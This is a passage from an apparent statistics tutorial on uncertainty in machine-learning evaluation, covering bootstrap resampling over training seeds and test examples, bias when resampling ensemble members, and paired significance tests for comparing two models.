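Some studies have a further layer of randomness. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 models (trained it further on a specific task) five times, with a different seed each time. In such cases they recommend resampling only the seeds used in the original training and averaging over all the fine-tuning runs for each drawn seed.

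### What the theorem guarantees

Sellam and colleagues proved that the method works when both K and n are large. Let θ be the mean score over all seeds and all examples. As K and n grow in a fixed proportion, the distributions of the error θ̂ − θ and of the bootstrap differences θ̂* − θ̂ approach the same normal distribution, centred on zero. The spread of the B values then correctly measures how far θ̂ tends to fall from θ.

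The theorem has three conditions:

- The seeds are independent draws, and so are the examples.
- The metric for each model is an average of one number per example, as accuracy is.
- The squares of these numbers have a finite mean. This must hold over all seeds and examples together, over examples for each seed, and over seeds for almost every example.

Accuracy always meets the third condition, because every number is 0 or 1. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It has no upper limit, so it can violate the condition.

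The second condition excludes AUC, but Sellam and colleagues conjecture that this exclusion is only an artefact of their proof. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) supports the conjecture by proving that resampling two or more crossed factors is valid for large samples, both for means and for smooth functions of the data's distribution.

Neither result helps much with K = 5. Sellam and colleagues could not prove how quickly the approximation improves, and intervals from three or five seeds have other problems, which a later section covers.

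### The variance of an average over seeds and examples

A simple model of the scores makes it possible to check any resampling scheme. Let xᵢₖ be the score of model k on example i, and write it as

xᵢₖ = μ + aₖ + bᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here μ is the mean over all seeds and examples. The seed effect aₖ is how much better model k does than the average model on unlimited examples. The example effect bᵢ is how much easier example i is than average for models of this kind. The interaction eᵢₖ is the remainder, which is positive when, for example, model k gets an image right that models trained with most other seeds get wrong.

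Each of the three effects averages to zero, and they are uncorrelated when seeds and examples are independent draws. The average of the whole table is

θ̂ = μ + (1/K) Σ aₖ + (1/n) Σ bᵢ + (1/(Kn)) ΣΣ eᵢₖ

If the effects have variances σ_a², σ_b² and σ_e², then an average of K independent seed effects has variance σ_a²/K. The same reasoning for the other two sums gives

variance of θ̂ = σ_a²/K + σ_b²/n + σ_e²/(Kn)

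*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives a more general form of this formula for incomplete tables, such as a table of film ratings in which not every customer has rated every film.

The middle term does not contain K because all the models answer the same n questions. An unusually easy test set raises every score, and averaging over models doesn't remove that increase.

Suppose a procedure has a mean accuracy of 70%, with K = 5 and n = 500. For right-or-wrong scores, the three variances must sum to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Let σ_a = 0.01, so that true accuracy varies by one percentage point between seeds, and let σ_b = 0.4, which leaves about 0.05 for σ_e². The square roots of the three terms are 0.45 points for seeds, 1.79 for examples and 0.45 for the interaction. The standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, 1.90 points. Training more models cannot reduce it below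 1.79 points.

The formula also explains what each one-sided method misses. The score of model k on the whole test set contains the average example effect, but so do the scores of all the other models, and it disappears when the researcher computes their spread. The expected value of s², the variance between the K scores, is therefore

expected s² = σ_a² + σ_e²/n

Dividing the variance of the scores across seeds by K gives σ_a²/K + σ_e²/(Kn), which omits the σ_b²/n term of the correct variance. Averaging each example over seeds and then resampling examples gives σ_b²/n + σ_e²/(Kn), which omits σ_a²/K. In the example, the standard error is 0.63 points from seeds alone and 1.84 points from examples alone.

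Published data show that either omission can be the worse one. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, and the 25 MultiBERTs on three language tasks. The language tasks are SST-2, the sentence-classification benchmark from the previous section, and RTE and MNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another. For each set of models, they report the standard deviation between runs and how strongly the runs correlate in which examples they get right. This is enough to estimate the standard error of a study with five seeds. All values except the number of examples are in percentage points.

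| Task | Test examples | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error, seeds only | Standard error, examples only | Standard error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1.36 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| RTE | 277 | 6.09 | 2.72 | 2.08 | 3.27 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

On SST-2, the standard error computed from seeds alone is less than a third of the correct one. The runs agree closely (all 25 get the same 82% of the examples right), so their scores barely differ, but a new set of 872 sentences could move all the scores together by most of a percentage point. Fine-tuning is unstable on RTE, where an interval computed from examples alone would be about a third too narrow. Sellam and colleagues also obtained smaller p-values in a gender-bias comparison when they resampled only seeds or only examples instead of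 both.

### Crossed and nested resampling

A common alternative draws a seed, then a fresh set of examples for that seed, and repeats this K times before averaging. Statisticians call this nested resampling. The Multi-Bootstrap instead uses crossed resampling, where all drawn seeds share one set of examples.

The nested scheme is correct when the data are nested. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) describes it for texts written by different people, where the analyst first draws people and then draws texts from each person's own writing. These data are nested because every text has exactly one author. Models that share a test set all answer the same questions, so their results are not nested.

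The nested scheme draws n fresh examples for each drawn model, so each model has its own sampling error with variance (σ_b² + σ_e²)/n. These K errors are independent, so averaging them divides the variance by K. The example part of the variance becomes σ_b²/(Kn) when it should be σ_b²/n. With n = 500, σ_b = 0.4 and K = 5, the standard error from this part should be 0.4/√500, or 1.8 points, but the nested scheme gives 0.8 points.

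The error grows with the number of seeds, so training more models makes the interval more misleading. With 25 seeds, the nested scheme would estimate the example part at 0.36 points, one fifth of its correct size.

The next table compares the schemes. The middle columns give the factor by which each scheme multiplies each term of the correct variance, assuming n is large. The last column shows the standard error for the example with five seeds.

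| Scheme | σ_a²/K | σ_b²/n | σ_e²/(Kn) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.90 |
| Resample all Kn scores as if independent | 1/n | 1/K | 1 | 0.92 |
| Nested | 1 − 1/K | 1/K | 2 − 1/K | 1.08 |
| Multi-Bootstrap | 1 − 1/K | 1 | 3 − 2/K | 1.97 |

The nested standard error is 57% of the correct one. If the estimate is normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval based on the nested standard error contains the true value only about 73% of the time.

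Nested resampling would be right if each model had its own independently collected test set. Knopov and Shvai show that s²/K then captures all of the variance, so no bootstrap is needed. Few studies meet this condition, because a benchmark normally has one fixed test set.

A method described as "hierarchical" may still use the crossed scheme. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* calls its method hierarchical but describes drawing participants and seeds within each replicate, which sounds like the crossed scheme. The code is a clearer guide, because a crossed bootstrap must draw the example indices before the loop over seeds. Sellam and colleagues' published implementation draws the indices once and applies them to all the selected columns.

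### Why the Multi-Bootstrap is slightly too wide

The Multi-Bootstrap is not exact either. It counts the interaction between seeds and examples up to three times: once because resampling seeds changes the average interaction, once because resampling examples also changes it, and once through the combination of the two. It also makes the seed term too small, multiplying it by 1 − 1/K, for the same reason that the ordinary bootstrap multiplies the variance of a mean by (n − 1)/n.

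*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) describes a proof by Peter McCullagh that no method in a very broad class of resampling methods estimates this variance without bias. Drawing rows and columns independently is the practical compromise.

Owen and Eckles call the compromise mildly conservative. In the worst case, where the interaction outweighs every other source of variance, the estimated variance is about three times too large and the interval about 1.7 times too wide. Treating all scores as independent can cause a much larger error. For the average of 100 million film ratings published by Netflix, it underestimates the contribution of differences between films to the variance by a factor of about 56,200.

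In model evaluation the excess is usually small, because some examples are much harder than others for every seed and σ_b²/n is larger than σ_e²/(Kn). In the numerical example, the Multi-Bootstrap gives 1.97 points instead of 1.90. The interaction matters more for the difference between two models' scores, because most of the shared example effect cancels.

### Adding a seed variance to a bootstrap variance

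A researcher can also estimate the two sources separately and add them. Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026), in *When Stillness Looks Fake*, used this method for a deepfake detector that tends to rate genuine videos as more likely fake when the person is not speaking. They retrained the detector with three seeds for each choice of training data, averaged their measure of this bias over the seeds, and computed

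SE² = V_boot + s²/3

V_boot is the variance from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the people in the test videos. People who shared a recording session are resampled together. The second term is the squared standard error from the three seeds. The interval is the mean ± t × SE, where t has two degrees of freedom.

For K seeds, the expected value of V_boot + s²/K is σ_a²/K + σ_b²/n + 2σ_e²/(Kn). The seed term is correct on average because s² divides by K − 1. The sum counts the interaction twice instead of once, but the Multi-Bootstrap counts it more than twice when there are three or more seeds. In the example, the standard error is 1.95 points.

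The weakness of the method is its t multiplier. With two degrees of freedom t is 4.30, more than twice the 1.96 of a normal distribution. That is reasonable if most of the uncertainty comes from three seeds, but too cautious if most of it comes from hundreds of test examples. For differences between training conditions, Cascone and colleagues use a more flexible rule that treats only the seed variances as poorly known. The same rule for a single mean is

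degrees of freedom = (K − 1) × (V_boot + s²/K)² / (s²/K)²

In the example, V_boot is 0.00034 and s²/K is 0.00004, which gives 361 degrees of freedom and a t of 1.97. The interval is then ±3.8 points, compared with ±5.4 with four degrees of freedom. The rule can make the interval too narrow when a few seeds happen to agree, because s² is then too small and the degrees of freedom too large. With only three seeds, the more cautious choice of K − 1 degrees of freedom is easier to defend.

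Researchers can also add variances when they have trained a model only once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, pools the variance between seeds over all training conditions that have several seeds and applies it to the conditions that have one. The rationale is that a condition with one seed varies as much as the others, even though its variance can't be estimated from that seed alone. This is plausible for closely related conditions. It would fail across tasks such as MNLI and RTE, where the standard deviations in the table above are 0.21 and 6.09 points, although the models share a training recipe.

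### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

For fully trained CIFAR-10 models, the standard deviation between seeds is a poor measure of how much the models differ in quality. In Jordan's split-half experiment, described in the first section, runs that did well on one half of the test images had almost no advantage on the other, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A researcher who retrains many times and keeps the run with the highest test accuracy therefore gains almost nothing on new images.

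The result depends on how long the models train, because stopping early leaves real differences between them and longer training removes nearly all of those differences. Jordan repeated the experiment with 60,000 runs at each of several shorter durations, and these runs tended to do well on one half of the test set if they did well on the other. After four epochs (passes through the training data), the standard deviation was 0.56 points for test-set accuracy and an estimated 0.52 points for true accuracy, compared with 0.15 and 0.03 after the full 64 epochs.

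After 64 epochs, the remaining variation is mostly interaction between seed and image. Different seeds fail on different images, and each model's errors occur almost independently from image to image. Jordan gives an example of two images that 36.2% and 60.7% of the models classify correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the models would get both right, and the observed share was 21.83%. Independent errors largely cancel over 10,000 images, but the models' accuracies still differ slightly.

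Jordan's formula for the variance of true accuracy removes this leftover noise:

estimate of σ_a² = n/(n − 1) × ( V − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ )

V is the between-run variance of test-set accuracy, and vᵢ is the between-run variance of the right-or-wrong score on image i. The sum is the value V would have if errors on different images were independent, and only the excess of V over the sum counts as a real difference between models. In the notation of this section, V estimates σ_a² + σ_e²/n and the formula isolates σ_a². The formula works on any table of stored predictions, but with few seeds the result is very noisy and may be negative.

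If the 0.15 in "94.4 ± 0.15" is a standard deviation over seeds, it depends on the size of the test set. With 40,000 test images instead of 10,000, the same training procedure would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 points, so standard deviations from benchmarks of different sizes are not comparable.

The 0.15 is also a poor basis for an error bar on the mean. For five runs, s/√K is 0.07 points. Jordan's figures imply that the full standard error is nearly three times as large, about 0.19 points, and that the example part alone is about 0.18. Training 100 models instead of five would reduce the full standard error only to about 0.18, whereas a test set four times as large would halve it.

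Jordan found exceptions besides short training. True accuracy varied noticeably between seeds when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images, and when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was high enough to reduce accuracy. Extra runs can be worthwhile when fine-tuning BERT-large, because there are real differences between its runs, but for the smaller BERT-base, keeping the best of many runs only overfits the validation set.

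## Intervals for ensemble results by resampling the trained models

A repeated study of a typical ensemble would use new members and new test examples. A researcher with K trained models and one ensemble made from all of them can simulate both changes by resampling the models and examples together, as the Multi-Bootstrap does for single models. The ensemble version differs only in when it averages, but this introduces a bias that the single-model version doesn't have.

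### Average the drawn models, then score once

1. Run all K models on all n test examples and store the predictions in a table with one row per example and one column per model.
2. Average the K predictions for each example and compute the metric once. This is the ensemble result, θ̂.
3. Draw K models with replacement.
4. For each example, average the predictions of the drawn models. A model that step 3 picked twice counts twice.
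5. Draw n examples with replacement.
6. Compute the metric once, from the averaged predictions on the drawn examples, and record it as θ̂*.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there are B values, and use them for an interval.

For classifiers, the stored predictions should be class probabilities, because step 4 has to average them.

### SpiderNets: ten repetitions and 313 images

*SpiderNets*, the study of fear-predicting vision models from the first section, applies this algorithm. Its data are 313 spider-related images, each with an average fear rating from 0 to 100 by spider-fearful adults. The study adapted four pretrained networks to predict these ratings and evaluated each by cross-validation. It split the images at random into five parts and trained five networks, each on four parts, then tested each on the remaining part. It did this ten times with new splits, so every image has ten predictions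 from networks that did not train on it.

A repetition therefore serves as a seed. The metric is the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. Each interval comes from 5,000 draws of ten repetitions and 313 images. The table shows the results for networks with all layers retrained.

| Pretrained network | Single-model error | 95% interval | Ensemble error | 95% interval |
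|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 10.68 | 9.85–11.53 | 10.15 | 9.34–11.08 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 10.05 | 9.26–10.84 | 9.65 | 8.89–10.53 |
| DeiT | 10.71 | 9.85–11.60 | 10.14 | 9.29–11.11 |
| DINOv2 | 9.78 | 9.02–10.57 | 9.13 | 8.34–10.03 |

DINOv2 has the lowest single-model error, 9.78, and the lowest ensemble error, 9.13. Some of the ensemble's improvement over single models comes from the cross-validation design. The ten networks that predict a given image were trained on partly different images, so together they learned from more data than any one of them did. The study therefore treats its ensemble errors as optimistic and its single-model errors as the main result.

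The widths of the single-model and ensemble intervals are not comparable. According to the methods section, the single-model bootstrap redraws the images separately within each repetition, while the ensemble bootstrap draws one set of images. The single-model method is the nested scheme criticised in the previous section. The published errors imply that this scheme would make the DINOv2 single-model interval about 0.6 wide, but the reported interval is 1.55 wide. A note under the results table describes a different scheme, with one repetition per draw, which would give a width of at least 1.7. Only the study's code could show which scheme produced the intervals.

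### Resampled ensembles contain duplicates

The ensemble intervals in the table all extend further above the estimate than below it (0.90 above and 0.79 below for DINOv2), as do those for the four networks in which the study trained only the final layers. The single-model intervals are almost symmetric. Duplicate members in the resampled ensembles would produce this pattern.

Drawing K models with replacement almost always picks some more than once. The omission probability given earlier for test items applies to models too, so the expected number of distinct members is K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴷ), which is 3.4 for K = 5 and 6.5 for K = 10. A second copy of a model adds no information, so the resampled ensemble is weaker than the real one.

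A similar loss occurs when researchers train models on bootstrap samples of the training data. *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items* (2016) points out that such models effectively learn from a smaller training set, and that users may overlook this.

For squared error, the size of the loss follows from the formula b² + v/m for an ensemble of m independent members, where b² is the error that averaging cannot remove and v is the variance between seeds. Let Nₖ be the number of times the resample contains model k. The weight of that model in the average is Nₖ/K. A weighted average of independent predictions has a variance equal to the variance of one prediction times the sum of the squared weights, so the expected error of the resampled ensemble is

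b² + v × E[Σ Nₖ²] / K²

Like the counts of test examples, each Nₖ is binomial, with mean 1 and variance 1 − 1/K, so the expected value of Nₖ² is 2 − 1/K. Adding up K such terms gives 2K − 1, and therefore

expected squared error of a resampled ensemble = b² + v(2K − 1)/K²

A real ensemble of K²/(2K − 1) members would have the same expected error as the resampled ensemble. This equivalent size is 2.8 for K = 5, 5.3 for K = 10, and close to K/2 for large K. It is smaller than the number of distinct members in the resampled ensemble because models drawn more than once get more weight.

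With b² = 2, v = 4 and K = 5, the real ensemble has an expected error of 2 + 4/5 = 2.80. The resampled ensembles average 2 + 4 × 9/25 = 3.44.

### One K-th of the gain is lost

The upward shift occurs in every data set where the members disagree, not just as a tendency over many studies, and a researcher can calculate it without resampling.

If five models predict 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15 for a test example with a true value of 10, their mean prediction is 11 and the ensemble's squared error is 1. The single-model squared errors are 4, 1, 1, 4 and 25, which average 7, so averaging the predictions reduces the error by 6. The five predictions have a variance of 6 (dividing by K). Each resample averages five draws from them, so the mean prediction varies around 11 across resamples with a variance of 6/5 = 1.2. The average squared error of the resampled ensembles is therefore 1 + 1.2 = 2.2.

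The variance between the members and the gain from averaging are both 6, and this is not a coincidence. For any set of predictions, the average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance around that mean. It follows that

average of θ̂* − θ̂ = (average single-model error − ensemble error) / K

Resampling therefore loses one K-th of what the ensemble gained, a fifth with five members and a tenth with ten.

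The published results for DINOv2 agree with this formula. *SpiderNets* also reports the root mean squared error, which is 12.53 for single models and 11.61 for the ensemble. The squares are about 157.0 and 134.8, so the ensemble reduces the mean squared error by 22.2. Resampled ensembles should lose a tenth of that gain, or 2.2, which gives a root mean squared error of around √137.0, or 11.70. The published interval runs from 10.59 to 12.82, and its midpoint is 11.705.

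The shift matters little in this study because, with 313 images, the interval is more than two points wide. It matters more with a large test set, since the width due to redrawing examples shrinks as n grows but the shift does not.

### A percentile interval that misses the reported value

Suppose the test set is so large that redrawing examples hardly changes the score, the models are equally good, and their deviations from the average model are unrelated from one example to the next. Jordan's results for fully trained CIFAR-10 models come close to this. Under these conditions, the error of a resampled ensemble depends only on its pattern of duplicates. The table lists the possible patterns for five members, again with b² = 2 and v = 4.

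| Copies of each drawn model | Probability | Equivalent number of members | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.8% | 5.0 | 2.80 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 38.4% | 3.6 | 3.12 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 28.8% | 2.8 | 3.44 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 19.2% | 2.3 | 3.76 |
| 3, 2 | 6.4% | 1.9 | 4.08 |
| 4, 1 | 3.2% | 1.5 | 4.72 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.0 | 6.00 |

The 95% percentile interval runs from 2.80 to 4.72, with the reported error of 2.80 at its lower end. An ensemble of five newly trained models would again have an error close to 2.80, so nearly all of the interval's width comes from duplicate models in the resamples.

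With ten members, the percentile interval excludes the ensemble's reported error of 2.40. Its lower limit is 2.56, because 98.3% of resamples contain at most eight distinct models and have an error of 2.56 or more.

These formulas do not hold for accuracy. But if larger ensembles are more accurate on a given task, resampled ensembles will tend to be less accurate than the real one, and the percentile interval will tend to be too low.

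### Basic and BCa intervals correct too much

The basic interval and BCa both overcorrect this kind of bias, although they seem suited to it. The basic interval reflects the resampled values around the estimate, and BCa shifts the quantiles when the estimate is not in the middle of the resampled values.

In the example with five members, the basic interval moves the centre from 3.44 to 2 × 2.80 − 3.44 = 2.16, but the correct centre is 2.80. The reflection assumes that the estimate has the same bias relative to the truth as the resamples have relative to the estimate. But the estimate here has no bias, because the five trained models are a fair sample of ensembles of that size. The difference of 0.64 between 3.44 and 2.80 arises only because resampling duplicates some of the models.

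In general, the basic interval centres on b² + v/K², the expected error of an ensemble with K² members. It would be nearly right as an interval for the error of an infinitely large ensemble, which is 2.00 in the example.

BCa behaves in the same way. If 16% of the resampled values lie below the estimate, z₀ is about −1. With zero acceleration, BCa then replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 0.004th and the 48th, so the lower limit depends on the most extreme resamples. If the resampled values are normally distributed, these limits are the same as those of the basic interval. If no resampled value lies below the estimate, z₀ is minus infinity and the method breaks down.

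A normal interval is safer because it stays centred on the reported value, but its width depends on the spread of the resamples, which may still be too large. In the example, the changing pattern of duplicates alone gives a standard error of 0.40 and an interval from 2.01 to 3.59, although real ensembles of five would barely differ.

RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, also centre their interval on the original estimate. They study bagging, which trains models on random subsamples of the data and averages their outputs. Their "cheap bootstrap" measures the spread as the root mean square distance of B recomputed values from the estimate, and multiplies it by a t quantile with B degrees of freedom. The t quantile allows B to be as small as 1, which helps when every recomputation requires training a new set of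 models. Stored predictions can be resampled without retraining, so this advantage doesn't apply to them. Measuring distances from the estimate would also add the duplicate shift to the spread, raising it from 0.40 to 0.76 in the example.

### Subsets from a larger pool

A researcher can avoid duplicates by training a pool of N models, with N larger than the ensemble size m, and drawing m of them without replacement. Every subset is then an ensemble of m distinct models with an expected error of b² + v/m.

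The price is that the subsets overlap. As the first section noted, this tends to make the standard deviation that Razafindralambo and colleagues computed over all ten pairs of their five diffusion models too small. For a plain average the effect has an exact size. If one model's value has variance σ², the average of a pair has variance σ²/2. The average over all ten pairs is simply the average of the five models, which has variance σ²/5. The expected squared distance of the pairs from their common average is the difference:

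σ²/2 − σ²/5 = (σ²/2) × (1 − 2/5)

The variance among the ten pairs is therefore only 60% of what it would be among separately trained pairs, and the standard deviation is 77%. For subsets of m models from a pool of N, the factor for the variance is 1 − m/N, which is zero when m = N because there is only one possible subset.

On CIFAR-10, the single networks of Razafindralambo and colleagues had an average Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 4.79, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The ensemble of five did worse, at 4.98, but this score has no standard deviation, so we can't tell how much another ensemble of five would differ. The same table gives the ensemble's training loss as 0.0280 ± 0.0005. That standard deviation comes from repeating the loss computation, which involves random noise, so it doesn't measure variation between ensembles either.

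Drawing m models from the pool with replacement has the opposite fault, because the spread is about right but the draw can still contain duplicates. By the same derivation as before, the resampled ensemble behaves like one with mN/(N + m − 1) members. The next table compares the two kinds of draw for an ensemble of five.

| Models in the pool | With replacement: equivalent number of members | Without replacement: standard deviation as a share of the correct one |
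|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 0.95 |

The last column is exact only for plain averages. Where it applies, a researcher can divide the observed standard deviation by √(1 − m/N), but this correction becomes unreliable as m approaches N.

*Glacier data assimilation on an Arctic glacier* (2025) drew ensembles of various sizes, with replacement, from a pool of 1,000 simulations. Even at an ensemble size of 1,000, the error still varied between draws. Without replacement, it would not have varied at that size, because every draw would have contained the whole pool. Neither result measures how a second set of 1,000 simulations would perform, and by the formula above, the resampled ensembles of 1,000 behave like ensembles of about 500.

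Enlarging the resample does not solve this problem for trained models. Razafindralambo and colleagues enlarge theirs for images, because their distance measure increases when there are fewer distinct images. They draw 15,823 images, of which about 63% should be distinct, to get roughly 10,000 different ones. Drawing more than K members from a pool of K trained models makes the members' weights more equal. As the resample grows, the resampled ensembles approach the real one and therefore each other, so the interval loses the variation between members.

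Large pools are practical when ensemble members take little compute to train. Gamst and colleagues trained 4,096 decision trees to study random forests of 256 trees. Drawing 256 trees from this pool with replacement gives the equivalent of a 241-tree forest, and drawing them without replacement understates the standard deviation of a plain average by only 3%.

For each test example, they compute the share p of trees that vote "positive". The number of positive votes in a forest of 256 trees then follows a binomial distribution with probability p, so they can calculate the chance that such a forest labels the example positive without drawing trees at random. Changing 256 to 128 or 512 shows the effect of forest size without further training.

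The method's weakness is that it adds up the variances of the test examples as if the votes on different examples were independent, even though the same trees vote on all of them. If some trees are consistently better than others, the confidence band is too narrow.

### What is proved about drawing with and without replacement

Suppose a function h turns any m models into one number, here the score of their ensemble. A U-statistic is the average of h over all subsets of m distinct models from a pool of N. A V-statistic is the average over all Nᵐ ordered draws with replacement. When m = N = K, the only subset is the full ensemble, so the reported score is a U-statistic. The average score of the resampled ensembles, with the test examples held fixed, approximates the V-statistic.

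*V-Statistics and Variance Estimation* (Zhou, Mentch and Hooker, 2019) applies V-statistics to models trained on subsamples of a data set. Its pool consists of training examples rather than trained models, but the core definitions require only independent draws and a function that ignores their order, so they also apply to models trained with different random seeds.

A U-statistic is unbiased and has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. With ten models, the average score of all 252 five-model ensembles therefore estimates a typical five-model result better than the average score of two non-overlapping ensembles of five.

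A V-statistic is a weighted sum of averages over sets of one to K distinct models. For K = 5, the weights are 3.8% for five distinct models, 38.4% for four, 48.0% for three, 9.6% for two and 0.2% for one. Resampling therefore mostly evaluates ensembles of three or four distinct models, with some counted more than once.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the two statistics have the same distribution in large samples if m grows more slowly than the fourth root of N. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, which gives an idea of how large the pool must be relative to the ensemble. RoyChowdhury and Lam reach the same conclusion under a slightly stronger growth condition and two conditions on h. The function h must be bounded, and replacing c of its m inputs must change its output by at most a constant times c/m.

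Squared error meets the conditions on h if the predictions and true values are bounded. Accuracy may not meet them, because replacing one member can change the ensemble's answer on many examples where the average probability is close to the threshold.

The growth condition excludes the usual case of drawing K models from K, so the theorems do not support the resampling algorithm at the start of this section. The duplicate formula shows that the two kinds of draw differ in this case.

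Zhou and colleagues also assume that the effect on the score of exchanging a single member does not vanish too quickly. This assumption can fail when all seeds are about equally good, as in the example where almost all of the percentile interval's width came from duplicate error.

Estimating the variance from subsets is also hard when the subsets are large. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the estimates for draws without replacement then tended to be too low. They also test a correction from earlier work that multiplies the variance by N(N − 1)/(N − m)², which is infinite when m = N. *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics* (2022) describes the variance problem as open for a general h when the subsets contain more than half of the pool. Beyond half, any two subsets must share a member, so the data no longer contain two independent ensembles to compare.

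### Separate ensembles, or one fixed ensemble

The only way to observe the variation between ensembles directly is to train several with no members in common. A researcher with 25 models can form five ensembles of five and treat each as a single model. The Multi-Bootstrap from the previous section then applies unchanged, with one column of averaged predictions per ensemble. Resampling whole ensembles creates no duplicate models within an ensemble.

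Training several ensembles takes a long time. In *SpiderNets*, one repetition of the fully retrained DINOv2 took about 17 hours on one graphics card, so the ten repetitions in the ensemble took about a week. Four more such ensembles would take another four weeks, and five ensembles would still be a small sample.

The researcher can instead keep the ensemble fixed, resample only the test examples, and state that the interval does not cover retraining. This requires no extra training and puts no duplicate models in the ensemble. The interval omits variation between ensembles, but that variation is often small because averaging removes much of the variation between seeds.

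The errors reported in *SpiderNets* let us estimate what this would change. The mean absolute error of 9.13 and root mean squared error of 11.61 imply a standard deviation of about 7.2 for the per-image absolute errors. Dividing by √313 gives a standard error of 0.41 and an interval from 8.34 to 9.92. The published interval, which also resamples the repetitions, runs from 8.34 to 10.03, so redrawing members raised only the upper limit, which is the effect duplicate members would have.

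The table compares the options for an ensemble of five. For the example with b² = 2 and v = 4, the third column shows where the resampled or repeated scores would centre after any correction.

| Method | Additional models to train | Centre (correct value 2.80) | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members with replacement, percentile interval | 0 | 3.44 | Can exclude the reported value |
| Members with replacement, basic or BCa interval | 0 | 2.16 | Overcorrects by the same amount |
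| Members with replacement, normal interval | 0 | 2.80 | Can be too wide |
| Subsets of five from a pool of ten | 5 | 2.80 | Standard deviation about 30% too small |
| Five separate ensembles | 20 | 2.80 | Cost, and only five scores |
| Examples only | 0 | 2.80 | Describes this ensemble, not a typical one |

With only five trained models, resampling the examples is the most defensible choice, provided the interval is labeled "one fixed ensemble". A researcher who needs to account for variation from retraining but cannot train more models can report the normal interval as a cautious approximation. The percentile interval is acceptable only if the duplicate shift is small compared with the interval's width, which for squared error can be checked with one subtraction and one division.

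## P-values and intervals for the difference between two models

Which of two models is better depends on the difference between their results. This difference has its own sampling error, so an interval for a single result rarely shows which model is better. Let δ be the true difference, model A's score minus model B's, and δ̂ the difference observed in the study.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that δ = 0. The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least as far from zero as δ̂ if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. A valid test then produces false positives in at most 5% of the studies in which the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is not the probability that the two models are equally good, and it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

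### The same drawn examples for both models

Suppose model A is the ensemble with 91.5% accuracy on 10,000 images, and model B is a second ensemble with 91.0% accuracy on the same images. The table gives invented counts of the images by outcome.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 8,950 | 200 |
| A wrong | 150 | 700 |

The observed difference is (200 − 150) / 10,000, or 0.5 percentage points. In the paired bootstrap, the researcher resamples the test set as for a single model, but scores both models on each resample and records the difference, δ*. The quantiles of the B differences give the interval.

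For accuracy, a formula gives the same answer. If only A is right on a share q_A of the examples and only B is right on a share q_B, the variance of the per-example difference is q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)², as Wang (2025) derives in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Here the variance is 0.035, which gives a standard error of 0.19 points and an interval from 0.13 to 0.87 points.

If the researcher drew separate rows for each model, the standard error would be 0.40 points and the interval would run from −0.28 to 1.28. The reason is the covariance term in

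Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

where X and Y are the two models' scores on a randomly drawn example. Images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the covariance is positive. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.078 + 0.082 − 0.125 = 0.035. Separate draws lose the last term, which more than quadruples the variance. Pairing would widen the interval only if the models tended to succeed on opposite examples.

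Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired variance of the difference about equals the variance of one model's scores. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores and makes the paired standard error about 71% of the unpaired one. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points for p < 0.05 in an unpaired test and by about 8 points in a paired test. Averaging each model's score over many generated answers to the same problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs, because it removes the randomness of individual answers.

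Pairing requires the results on each example, which many publications don't provide. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, therefore also includes unpaired tests for when only overall accuracies are public.

### Overlapping intervals do not show equality

The separate intervals for the two ensembles run from 90.95 to 92.05% and from 90.44 to 91.56%. They overlap for more than half their length, but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

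If both scores have standard error s, their 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √2 × s, so a difference of 2.77s is enough for significance. A positive correlation ρ between the scores reduces this standard error to √(2(1 − ρ)) × s. In the example, ρ is 0.78, so a difference of about 1.3s is enough.

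Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) reduce this problem in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* by plotting 83.4% intervals, which just touch when two independent scores differ by 2.77s. This adjustment is too small for correlated scores. A correlation of ρ = 0.78 would require 48% intervals, which few readers would know how to interpret. Longjohn and colleagues consider an interval for the difference more appropriate.

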